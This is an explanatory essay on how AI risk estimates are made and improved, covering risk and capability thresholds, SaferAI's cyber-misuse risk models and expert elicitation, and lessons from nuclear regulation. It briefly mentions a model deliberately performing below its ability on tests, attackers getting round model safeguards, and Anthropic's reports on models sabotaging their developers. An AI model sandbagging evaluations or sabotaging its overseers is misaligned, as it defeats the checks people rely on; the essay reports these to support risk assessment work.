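# Improving AI risk estimates through practice, testing and records of near misses and minor harms

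## What an AI risk estimate is and why it is still unreliable

An AI risk estimate gives the probability that an AI system will cause a given amount of harm over a given period. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have made such estimates for decades, and their regulators compare them with fixed limits. Developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available) face comparable decisions when they start a large training run or release a model. They have mostly relied on tests of what a model can do, because estimates of the harm it will cause are still too uncertain to determine the decision.

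### Risk, estimates and thresholds

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a company about to release a model might want to know the chance that cybercriminals with access to it will cause at least $1 billion of damage in the following year (all figures here are invented). Its risk estimate could be a single number such as 6%, a range such as 2% to 15%, or a category such as "unlikely". Cybercriminals could cause that much damage without the model, so the company also needs to estimate the baseline risk, which is the chance that they would. If the risk with the model is 6% and the baseline is 4%, the model's uplift, or the increase in risk it causes, is 2 percentage points.

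A risk threshold is a limit that a company or regulator sets in advance on how much estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. If a company set this limit at 1 point and estimated an increase of 2 points, it would have to add safeguards and estimate again. In US aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

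Such a limit means little unless it specifies a time period and a baseline. A one-year period fits the business calendar but leaves out a weapons project that takes three years. People can also disagree about the baseline, which could be a world without AI, a world with the models already on sale, or one that includes the models competitors are about to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that the last choice could lead every company to act recklessly on the grounds that its rivals will.

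*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic measure for misuse, which in the simplest case is the likelihood multiplied by the damage. An extra 2% chance per year of losing exactly $1 billion has an expected harm of $20 million a year, and so does an extra one in 50,000 chance per year of losing $1 trillion. Many people would fear the second more. Some regulators therefore reduce the likelihood they allow faster than the damage rises. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, falls a hundredfold in likelihood when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

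A capability threshold is a model ability, also chosen in advance, at which a company must take extra safety measures. In the example, it might be the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Such thresholds are practical because testers can look for the ability before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted them by 2024. But the same ability will do less damage if few criminals can get access to the model or if companies repair their software quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

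### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, regard risk thresholds as the better standard in principle. A limit in deaths or dollars refers directly to harm to society, and regulators can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the limit is set before the risk is estimated, a company cannot decide after an awkward result that the risk was acceptable all along. But they consider present estimates too unreliable to support a strict rule that would allow a model's release at 0.9 points of uplift and block it at 1.1.

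They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a cause to a harm and gives a quantity for each step. It uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit. That level becomes the capability threshold used for day-to-day decisions. A company may also compare the risk estimate for a particular AI model directly with the limit, provided that it treats the result as one consideration among several.

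An estimate above the limit could, for example, require the company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might hold a veto. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is generous, because a company can find reasons to distrust an estimate it doesn't like.

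The arrangement assumes that capability tests are much more certain than risk estimates, which is probably true of them as measurements. But whoever decides which ability is too dangerous has to judge the likely harm, and nobody can check that judgement unless it is written down. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

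### Why estimation is hard

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking. Little had changed by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which method is the best available, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use the best available method.

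One cause is the shortage of past incidents. The catastrophes that AI risk models deal with have not happened, so estimators cannot count how often they occur. Smaller incidents are more common, at least in cybercrime, where *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. But Jackson and colleagues note that the public lists of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it, and that reported damage varies widely from source to source. Estimators are also losing their baseline, because once most criminals use AI for routine work, nobody can observe how much damage they would have done without it.

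Rare and extreme events would be hard to estimate even with good records. An event with a yearly chance of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of never appearing in a century of data. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years still puts an upper bound on that risk. But the absence of an event does not show how bad the worst case would be. In cybercrime, a few enormous losses may account for much of the total, and Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates the risk when they do.

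A risk estimate covers only the paths to harm that somebody thought to include, so Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current risk models work as lower bounds. A company with a risk limit also needs to know how high the risk could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured familiar kinds of attack. They think this may be justified over twelve months, since new combinations of attacker, method and target are likely to be a small part of the total. That is reasonable for a short period, but the size of the part left out is itself a guess.

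Poor understanding of AI systems makes these problems worse. Classical safety engineering requires a list of the ways a machine can fail. Engineers can write one for a cooling pump, but nobody can write one for a language model, which works in open-ended settings and can produce a wrong answer that looks right. Tests may also underestimate what a model can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed below its ability. Murray and colleagues warn that such an error would lower every estimate that uses the test.

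Finally, no single party has all the necessary knowledge. The company in the example knows what its model can do and how customers use it. Intelligence agencies know more about how many criminal groups are active, what they want and which targets are weak. Estimators ask specialists to fill the gaps, but few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used nine cybersecurity experts for its estimates of uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of such expert judgement for frontier AI as underexplored. Companies also have an interest in reporting low risk, so outsiders have reason to doubt even their careful estimates.

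### The steps that could improve estimates

Koessler and colleagues do not treat these difficulties as permanent. They ask regulators and companies to improve estimation methods, gain experience using them, study how reliable the results are, and collect data on risk factors, near misses and small-scale harm.

A risk factor is a measurable condition that makes harm more or less likely, such as the number of criminal groups that use the model. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because a safeguard or chance stopped it. For example, intruders might use the model to get into a payment network, but a bank's monitoring system cuts them off before they move any money. Small-scale harm is actual damage far smaller than the threshold is meant to prevent, such as a $200,000 ransom. All three occur more often than billion-dollar losses, so they could supply some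 of the evidence that the catastrophes do not.

Koessler and colleagues make the whole recommendation in one sentence. They repeat parts of it elsewhere and, for more detail, refer to a paper that was still forthcoming in 2024. They do not explain how to establish that an estimate deserves trust, or how many near misses provide as much evidence as one disaster. Those details have to come from other AI research and from industries that began estimating their risks much earlier.

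### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call an estimate unreliable may mean that it is inaccurate, that other estimators would not reproduce it, or that it is too vague to act on. An estimate can have one of these problems without another, and each problem has a different remedy.

The accuracy of a risk estimate is judged by what happens afterwards. A single year cannot show whether 6% was right, because both an attack and a quiet year are compatible with it. Over many estimates, an observer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If forecasters give each of a hundred events a 6% chance, about six should occur. Checking an estimate for one rare event takes much longer. A decade without a billion-dollar loss has a probability of about 66% if the true yearly chance is 4%, and about 54% if it is 6%, so ten quiet years would do little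 to show which figure was right. Insurers can test a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues see no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk, and waiting for such a record to build up would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk.

Consistency between estimators is easier to observe. If one team puts the company's uplift at 2 points and another at 0.1, at least one is wrong, and comparing their assumptions may show where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should raise confidence. They add that teams with very different totals may still rank the safeguards in the same order, which is often what a decision-maker needs. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can give the same answer and both be wrong.

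How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. An estimate that uplift is between 0.1 and 5 points can't show whether it exceeds a limit of 1 point, but is enough to show that it falls below a limit of 10. Jackson and colleagues therefore hold that a risk model's quality can be judged only in relation to its intended use. A rough figure may be enough for choosing which safeguard to buy first, while enforcing a threshold may call for cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

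### Whether to put numbers on AI risk now

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk, want numerical estimates because they can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if modellers forecast a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, they know that they must revisit their assumptions. Numbers also show where experts disagree and by how much. Murray and colleagues recognise that forecasts are hard to check this way, because AI models and criminal behaviour change at the same time and an analyst can rarely trace a trend to a particular level of AI ability.

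The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, is more reserved. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls producing reliable risk estimates "a complex and imprecise task" because historical data is lacking, failures may be unprecedented, and it is hard to model how people and institutions will respond to a technology with so many uses. The Forum prefers capability thresholds for now and would give risk thresholds a larger role once robust methods exist.

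Similar doubts came up at the AI Action Summit, where the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI companies and researchers together with people from aviation and nuclear power. According to the OECD's summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought numerical limits were hard to set for systems that are new, constantly changing and general in purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That reply addresses novelty better than generality, since a reactor serves one purpose. Participants also cautioned that a probability can conceal a value judgement. Calling a 1-point uplift acceptable means deciding how much risk other people should tolerate, which is not a technical decision however precise the number is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) supports measurable limits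 but argues that a threshold is meaningful only if crossing it triggers a policy or procedure.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that does not necessarily represent the institute's views. They examined five developers' safety frameworks, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. In their reading, the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and write as if the remaining risk were small. The companies also treat a failure to find a dangerous ability as evidence that the model lacks it, although a test can show only the least that a model can do. None of the frameworks set out a process for assigning probabilities to dangers the company might have missed.

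Because knowledge is still poor, the Forum thinks developers should rely on capability thresholds until the methods improve, while Collman and colleagues think it is a reason for developers to declare the total risk they believe they are running, at least to auditors and regulators with the power to halt the work. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, as long as the company states its uncertainty and explains how it arrived at the number. They believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and they expect an honest total to show that further scaling is reckless. A reader who disagrees could still accept their argument for disclosure, since a published figure would give both sides something definite to dispute.

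## How a numerical estimate is built

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a method for turning an AI model's test results into an estimate of yearly damage. The method has six steps: choose scenarios, build a risk model for each, estimate the baseline, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate the uplift, and combine the estimates by simulation. SaferAI and outside specialists applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

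### Choosing scenarios and building the risk model

Cybercrime is too varied to estimate as a whole, so the team sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. They took the attackers from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the best cyber units of leading states. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. The team favoured those that had been common in the past and dropped any that were unrealistic, unlikely to change with AI, or close copies of others. The nine that remained range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. They include two pairs in which the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI helps attackers take on larger victims.

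Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attempt. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly damage. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That gives 500 attempts, 10 successes and $10 million of damage a year.

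The chance that an attack succeeds is hard to guess as a whole, so the team divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' actions into 14 tactics. Their baseline for ransomware against small companies gives attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running their own code there, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading to other machines, 80% of locking the files and about 30% of getting paid. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked, so the team can multiply them. The result is about 3%, leaving out steps that nearly always succeed. The calculation is different for alternative routes. If an intruder can try two independent ways in, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

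Small steps are easier to estimate than large ones, and estimating them separately shows where a defence would do most good. But Murray and colleagues point out that a specialist who judges a whole break-in can draw on experience of many routes, while a list of named routes always misses some. Specialists may also picture different attacks at different steps, in which case multiplying their estimates describes no attack that could really happen. The team also treats each step as either a success or a failure, although real intruders often partly succeed.

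### Estimating the baseline

For the baseline, the team collected figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the press. Most were two or three years old, which helped because criminals made little use of AI then. But the records have large gaps. Attackers rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Several entries in the ransomware model include a warning that the sources are weak.

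A specialist reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the specialist's changes. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works as planned. The test is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because the team had warned him that some values might be false and two of his objections were mild. When they raised the chance of running code from 50% to 85%, he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted the false values.

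### Linking AI ability to the factors

The fourth step is to choose a measurable sign of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them on a new model. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI are more direct, but they cost more and soon go out of date.

The cyber study used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and the time taken by the fastest human team shows how hard each one is. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks had no reliable order of difficulty, so a language model ranked them and a specialist checked part of the ranking. Neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation, but the team still had to use them for steps such as collecting a ransom, where many experts found it hard to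 see what a coding test implied about the step.

The fifth step is to estimate the uplift. The team asks specialists what value a factor would take if a given task were the hardest that an AI could solve reliably (more than nine times in ten) and the attackers had full use of that AI. The specialists answer for about five tasks of rising difficulty. The answers form a curve, so that modellers can later look up the risk from a new model once they know its score. In the invented example, the specialists might expect a certain level of ability to have these effects:

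| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $25.9 million | 2.6 |

No factor rises by more than half, but together they raise the expected damage 2.6-fold, an uplift of $15.9 million a year. The cyber study mostly reports ratios, which allow comparison between scenarios of very different size. The team measures each factor's contribution with the logarithms of the ratios, because logarithms add up when ratios multiply. By that measure, the higher chance of success accounts for 43% of the uplift in the example, and each of the other factors for 19%.

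### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from specialists. The best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 1950s. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the method's core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts first answer alone, then see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the rest.

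SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The experts then meet to discuss the points they disagree on most. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, which need not differ from the first or match the others'. The organisers combine these second estimates.

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. For the success rate in the example, an expert might give 1.5%, 6%, 3% and 80%. Thinking about the extremes first, and then judging one's own range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

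The procedure is slow, taking up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, according to Murray and colleagues. The ransomware model for small companies had ten factors to estimate at five levels of ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. To save time, the team did not ask about probabilities already at 85% or more. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, led the discussion. The team weighted all nine experts' estimates equally, although some other fields give more weight to experts who score well on questions with known answers.

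### Combining the estimates by simulation

The experts' answers are ranges, and multiplying their extremes would overstate the uncertainty in the result. Suppose each "with AI" figure in the table could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, so that the true number of attackers probably lies between 60 and 240. If all four figures were too low by a factor of 2, the true damage would be 16 times the estimate. An error that large is unlikely, because four independent errors will rarely all be in the same direction.

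Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them to get a total. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total in the example is uncertain by a factor of about 4, or from $6.5 million to $104 million. As a rule of thumb, raising the factor of 2 to the square root of the number of factors gives the total's uncertainty, so with ten factors the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 9.

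The average of the simulated totals is higher than the middle total, because an upward error adds more dollars than a downward error by the same factor takes away. If each twofold range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the middle total in the example stays at $25.9 million, but the average is about $37 million.

Errors cancel out less when they have a common cause. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on all four factors, which pushes the uncertainty from 4 towards 16. SaferAI's simulation therefore takes all the values in a run from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves that person's optimism or pessimism.

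The spread describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If 90% of the runs exceeded $1 billion, the modellers would be 90% sure that the average was above $1 billion, but they would not have shown that a given year has a 90% chance of such damage. Checking an estimate against a risk threshold that limits the chance of a billion-dollar year would need a second layer of simulation, which Murray and colleagues describe but leave out to keep the method simple.

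### What the cyber study found

Expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models when attackers used the best AI the team could document in October 2025. Amateur phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to gain access to a company's accounts, had the largest relative increase. Expected damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the selected tasks. All four factors contributed to the increases, but their contributions varied by scenario, and the number of attempts was never the main cause. The team thought it had probably understated the best AI's ability, because the BountyBench rankings did not include newer models.

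Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. This is odd, since a skilled attacker can ignore a tool that doesn't help. The human experts had worked only on ransomware against small companies, and a language model supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios. The model's written rationale was that current AI would cause skilled attackers more trouble than it saved. The team also found a statistical cause in the model's ranges, which were often much narrower than the baseline ranges. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $10 million. The team's formula for quantities gives an average of $2.4 million. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but a range from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average drops to $1 million, so the damage appears to fall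 by more than half.

The nine human experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. They disagreed more when the hypothetical AI was more capable. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by other criminals. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. AI could also speed up the technical work, but more attacks would draw more police attention. The experts' probability estimates were closer together, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

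The experts' ranges were an uneven guide to their uncertainty. The team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

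The four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on one of them would still leave much of it. That makes it harder to choose which factor to measure first.

### Language models as estimators

The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, because nine scenarios required thousands of estimates. They gave it five invented profiles of security specialists and asked for a best guess, a range and reasons from each. They then compared its answers with those of the nine human experts on the one scenario both had estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the gaps multiply too. The increase in total risk calculated from the experts' estimates was therefore much larger than the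 model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people and the language model started from the same baseline, and a step that already succeeds 70% of the time can rise by only 30 percentage points. The five profiles also agreed with one another more than the nine people did, but this may only mean that the profiles were too similar. In some cases the model's estimate of harm fell when the hypothetical AI became more capable, even though the instructions said this AI could also do all the easier tasks.

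The instructions may have made the model's estimates cautious. In their published prompts, Murray and colleagues told the model that it had been overconfident in the past and that mistakes by the attackers' AI make failure more likely. Problems of that kind appear in the model's explanations for the scenarios where damage fell. The team lists testing other prompts as future work. Nobody knows whether the human estimates are more accurate, and in an earlier comparison the model's estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups.

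*Scalable Delphi* focuses on evaluating panels of language models before anyone relies on them. It cites earlier work in which a language model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Good agreement on one ransomware scenario is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on the other eight scenarios.

SaferAI's team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions but thinks the results can support rough comparisons, such as which attacks or steps deserve attention first. Even rankings should be used carefully, since a defender who sorted the scenarios by uplift would put espionage near the bottom, partly because of the narrow ranges.

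### Which inputs are data and which are judgement

The benchmark scores and parts of the baseline are data, such as reported ransom payments and surveys of how many companies use a given defence. The baseline figures for attackers, attempts and success at each step combine patchy records with judgement. Every uplift figure is a judgement, whether a person or a language model produced it, because no data connect a benchmark score to the amount of crime. The modellers also use judgement to choose the scenarios, the steps and the benchmark for each factor.

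Two further assumptions raise the estimates substantially. The first is that attackers have full access to the AI, with no safeguards in the way. The team justifies this by arguing that determined attackers can still get round the safeguards of even the best AI models. If criminals in the invented example had only a 50% chance of doing so, the expected damage would be about $18 million instead of $25.9 million. The second is that companies adopt no new defences in response, including defences that use AI. The team leaves these out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. However, leaving out some routes and rare huge losses lowers the estimates, and the net effect is unknown.

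Experiments could replace some of the judgement. Researchers could give one group of testers an AI model, withhold it from another, and compare how often each group breaks into a practice network. But nobody can run a realistic version of this with a state's espionage unit, and such experiments can only measure AI that already exists. SaferAI relies on benchmarks and experts partly because it also wants estimates for future models.

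### Criticism and use outside cybercrime

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, discussed the method with other specialists at a workshop in 2026. Participants thought benchmark results were insufficient for risk models because benchmarks measure ability rather than harm. They wanted tests designed for particular scenarios and considered simulated networks like those of the UK AI Security Institute promising.

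They also questioned the assumption that the factors are independent. More groups would probably take up ransomware if it succeeded more often, so an error in the estimated chance of success would also mean an error in the estimated number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link. Including every such link would be a lot of work, since ten factors make 45 pairs.

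The main alternative that Jackson and colleagues consider puts more of these links into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition's probability depends on its causes. It can include defences and causes that several steps share. SaferAI's models already use a simple network of this kind, so the choice is mostly about how many links to include. The number of questions grows quickly, because a condition with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders react to each other. Given how few experts SaferAI could recruit, the simpler structure is a reasonable start, as long as the modellers check how much adding the most important links would change the result.

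Murray and colleagues believe the method also suits risks from biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes applying it to biological attacks. Biologists have no record comparable to the decades of breach reports that cybersecurity experts can use, so they must reason about attacks that have never happened. The proposal therefore calls for panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, and for training in how to state probabilities. A chain of steps would still show where panel members disagreed, but much less of the baseline would come from data.

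*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method on a much wider range of harms. Its panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, thirty times the size of SaferAI's, considered 24 kinds of AI risk. These included misinformation and discrimination, and Murray and colleagues make no claims about harms such as bias. For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations take cost-effective precautions. But an expert who judges a whole category of harm doesn't have to say how many people would try to cause it or how often they would succeed, so it is harder to tell why two experts disagree.

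## How companies and regulators gain experience with estimates

A company that follows SaferAI's six steps has one set of estimates for a single point in time. It still doesn't know whether its staff estimate well, which facts they lack, or how soon the estimates will be out of date. People learn these things by estimating the same risks repeatedly and comparing each result with the earlier ones.

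Practice at estimating risk works best on a fixed schedule. If a company makes estimates only when a model is ready for release, its staff always work under pressure to approve the model, and nobody looks again at the models already in use. Staff also need to write down each estimate before they know the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to believe they expected it. Writing down their reasons helps them find out which assumption failed. When they change an estimate, they should keep the old figure next to the new one so others can see how far it moved and why.

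Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, while there is still time for a proper discussion, because they expect people to find it hard to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

### A register of estimates

A register is a dated list of estimates in a standard form. The entry below is an invented example for a company with a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks.

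| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Criminals using the company's model cause at least $10 million of damage in a single cyberattack |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Probability | 20%, with a range of 10% to 35% |
| Reasons | Criminals did this twice in three years with rival models, and this model writes better attack code |
| Assumptions | Misuse filters are on for every user |
| Estimator | The company's risk team (average of four separate estimates) |
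| Date | 10 December 2024 |
| Test for the outcome | By 30 June 2026, a police, court or insurer's report names the model and the damage |
| Revision | 35% on 2 May 2025, after a way round the filters appeared online |
| Outcome | Happened: an attack on a hospital group in August 2025 cost $14 million |
| Check of assumptions | The filters had been off for one group of business customers since February 2025 |

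One attack doesn't show that 20% was too low, but the company has already learned from this entry that the team wrongly assumed the filters covered every user. The team can now look for other estimates that rest on the same assumption.

The team fixed the test for the outcome in advance because companies and investigators can disagree about what caused an attack. Without a test, the company could argue afterwards that its model played only a small part. The team chose a loss of $10 million because it could expect some attacks of that size within a few years. Estimates of catastrophes belong in the register too. The team will probably never have an outcome to record for them, but it can still check the assumptions behind them.

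A register is useful only if it is complete, because a company that could leave out embarrassing entries could make its record look better than it is. If an entry contains details that would help an attacker, the company could give it to a regulator in confidence, with the date attached, instead of publishing it.

### How US nuclear regulators learned

US nuclear regulators took twenty years to get from their first full risk estimate to a general policy on using such estimates. Until the 1970s, they mostly required plants to be able to survive a fixed list of accidents, using backup systems and generous safety margins, and did not calculate how likely those accidents were.

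The first full estimate was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, examined two reactors. It traced what could happen after each initial fault, and worked backwards from each failed safety system to the possible causes. The team estimated that a given reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other hazards, including meteorites, and made nuclear power look very safe.

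After critics objected, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, three years after publication, the group reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and it couldn't tell whether the team's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

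Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. The NRC had been right to distrust the study's total, but the study's account of where the danger lay had been useful. The accident revived interest in the method, and the NRC also began to analyse near misses at working plants.

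In 1983 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals for a trial period. During the trial, its staff were not to use the goals in licensing decisions. The NRC made them final in 1986. Koessler and colleagues note that US regulators use such goals to judge whether nuclear plants need new general requirements. The goals therefore affect individual plants mostly through the rules that all plants must follow.

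In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every operator to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most built a probabilistic model to find them. The NRC wanted the operators' own staff to take part so that the people who ran a plant would understand how it could fail. The work took most operators several years. It showed that plants of similar design could have quite different weak points, often in supporting systems such as electricity or cooling water, and many operators made changes as a result.

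In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. The estimates were to complement the older rules and safety margins. Under guidance from 1998, a change to a plant counts as a very small increase in risk if it raises the chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year. The operator must still keep enough backup systems and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC calls such decisions "risk-informed" because the estimate is one reason among several.

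British nuclear regulators leave room for judgement in a different way, by setting two limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries with two such limits, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An error in the estimate then matters less, because the estimate will often still fall between the limits.

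AI developers could copy most of these steps, but they have less data to start with and less time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that nuclear engineers can often base estimates on how frequently components have failed in the past. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. If an AI company took three years to review an estimate, hardly anyone would still be using the model.

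### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of its risk assessments than most developers, and it began with a practice report. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" and described the work as practice for obligations the company might have in future. No decision depended on the result, because Anthropic (2025) had already decided that the model in question, Claude Opus 4, was below the capability threshold that would require such a report.

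Reports became a regular duty in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set rules for their timing, contents and outside review. The first under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers the company's safeguards as well as its models, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic said it expected to publish a new one every three to six months. It rated four dangers:

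| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that gives it access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or creates further dangers | Very low |
| People with few resources obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

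For each danger, Anthropic considers both the risk its own models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. This partly addresses the baseline problem, because a company can't make its risk look small merely by pointing to its rivals. Anthropic also says it is assessing sabotage early partly because it expects to gain experience with problems that will recur in other risks.

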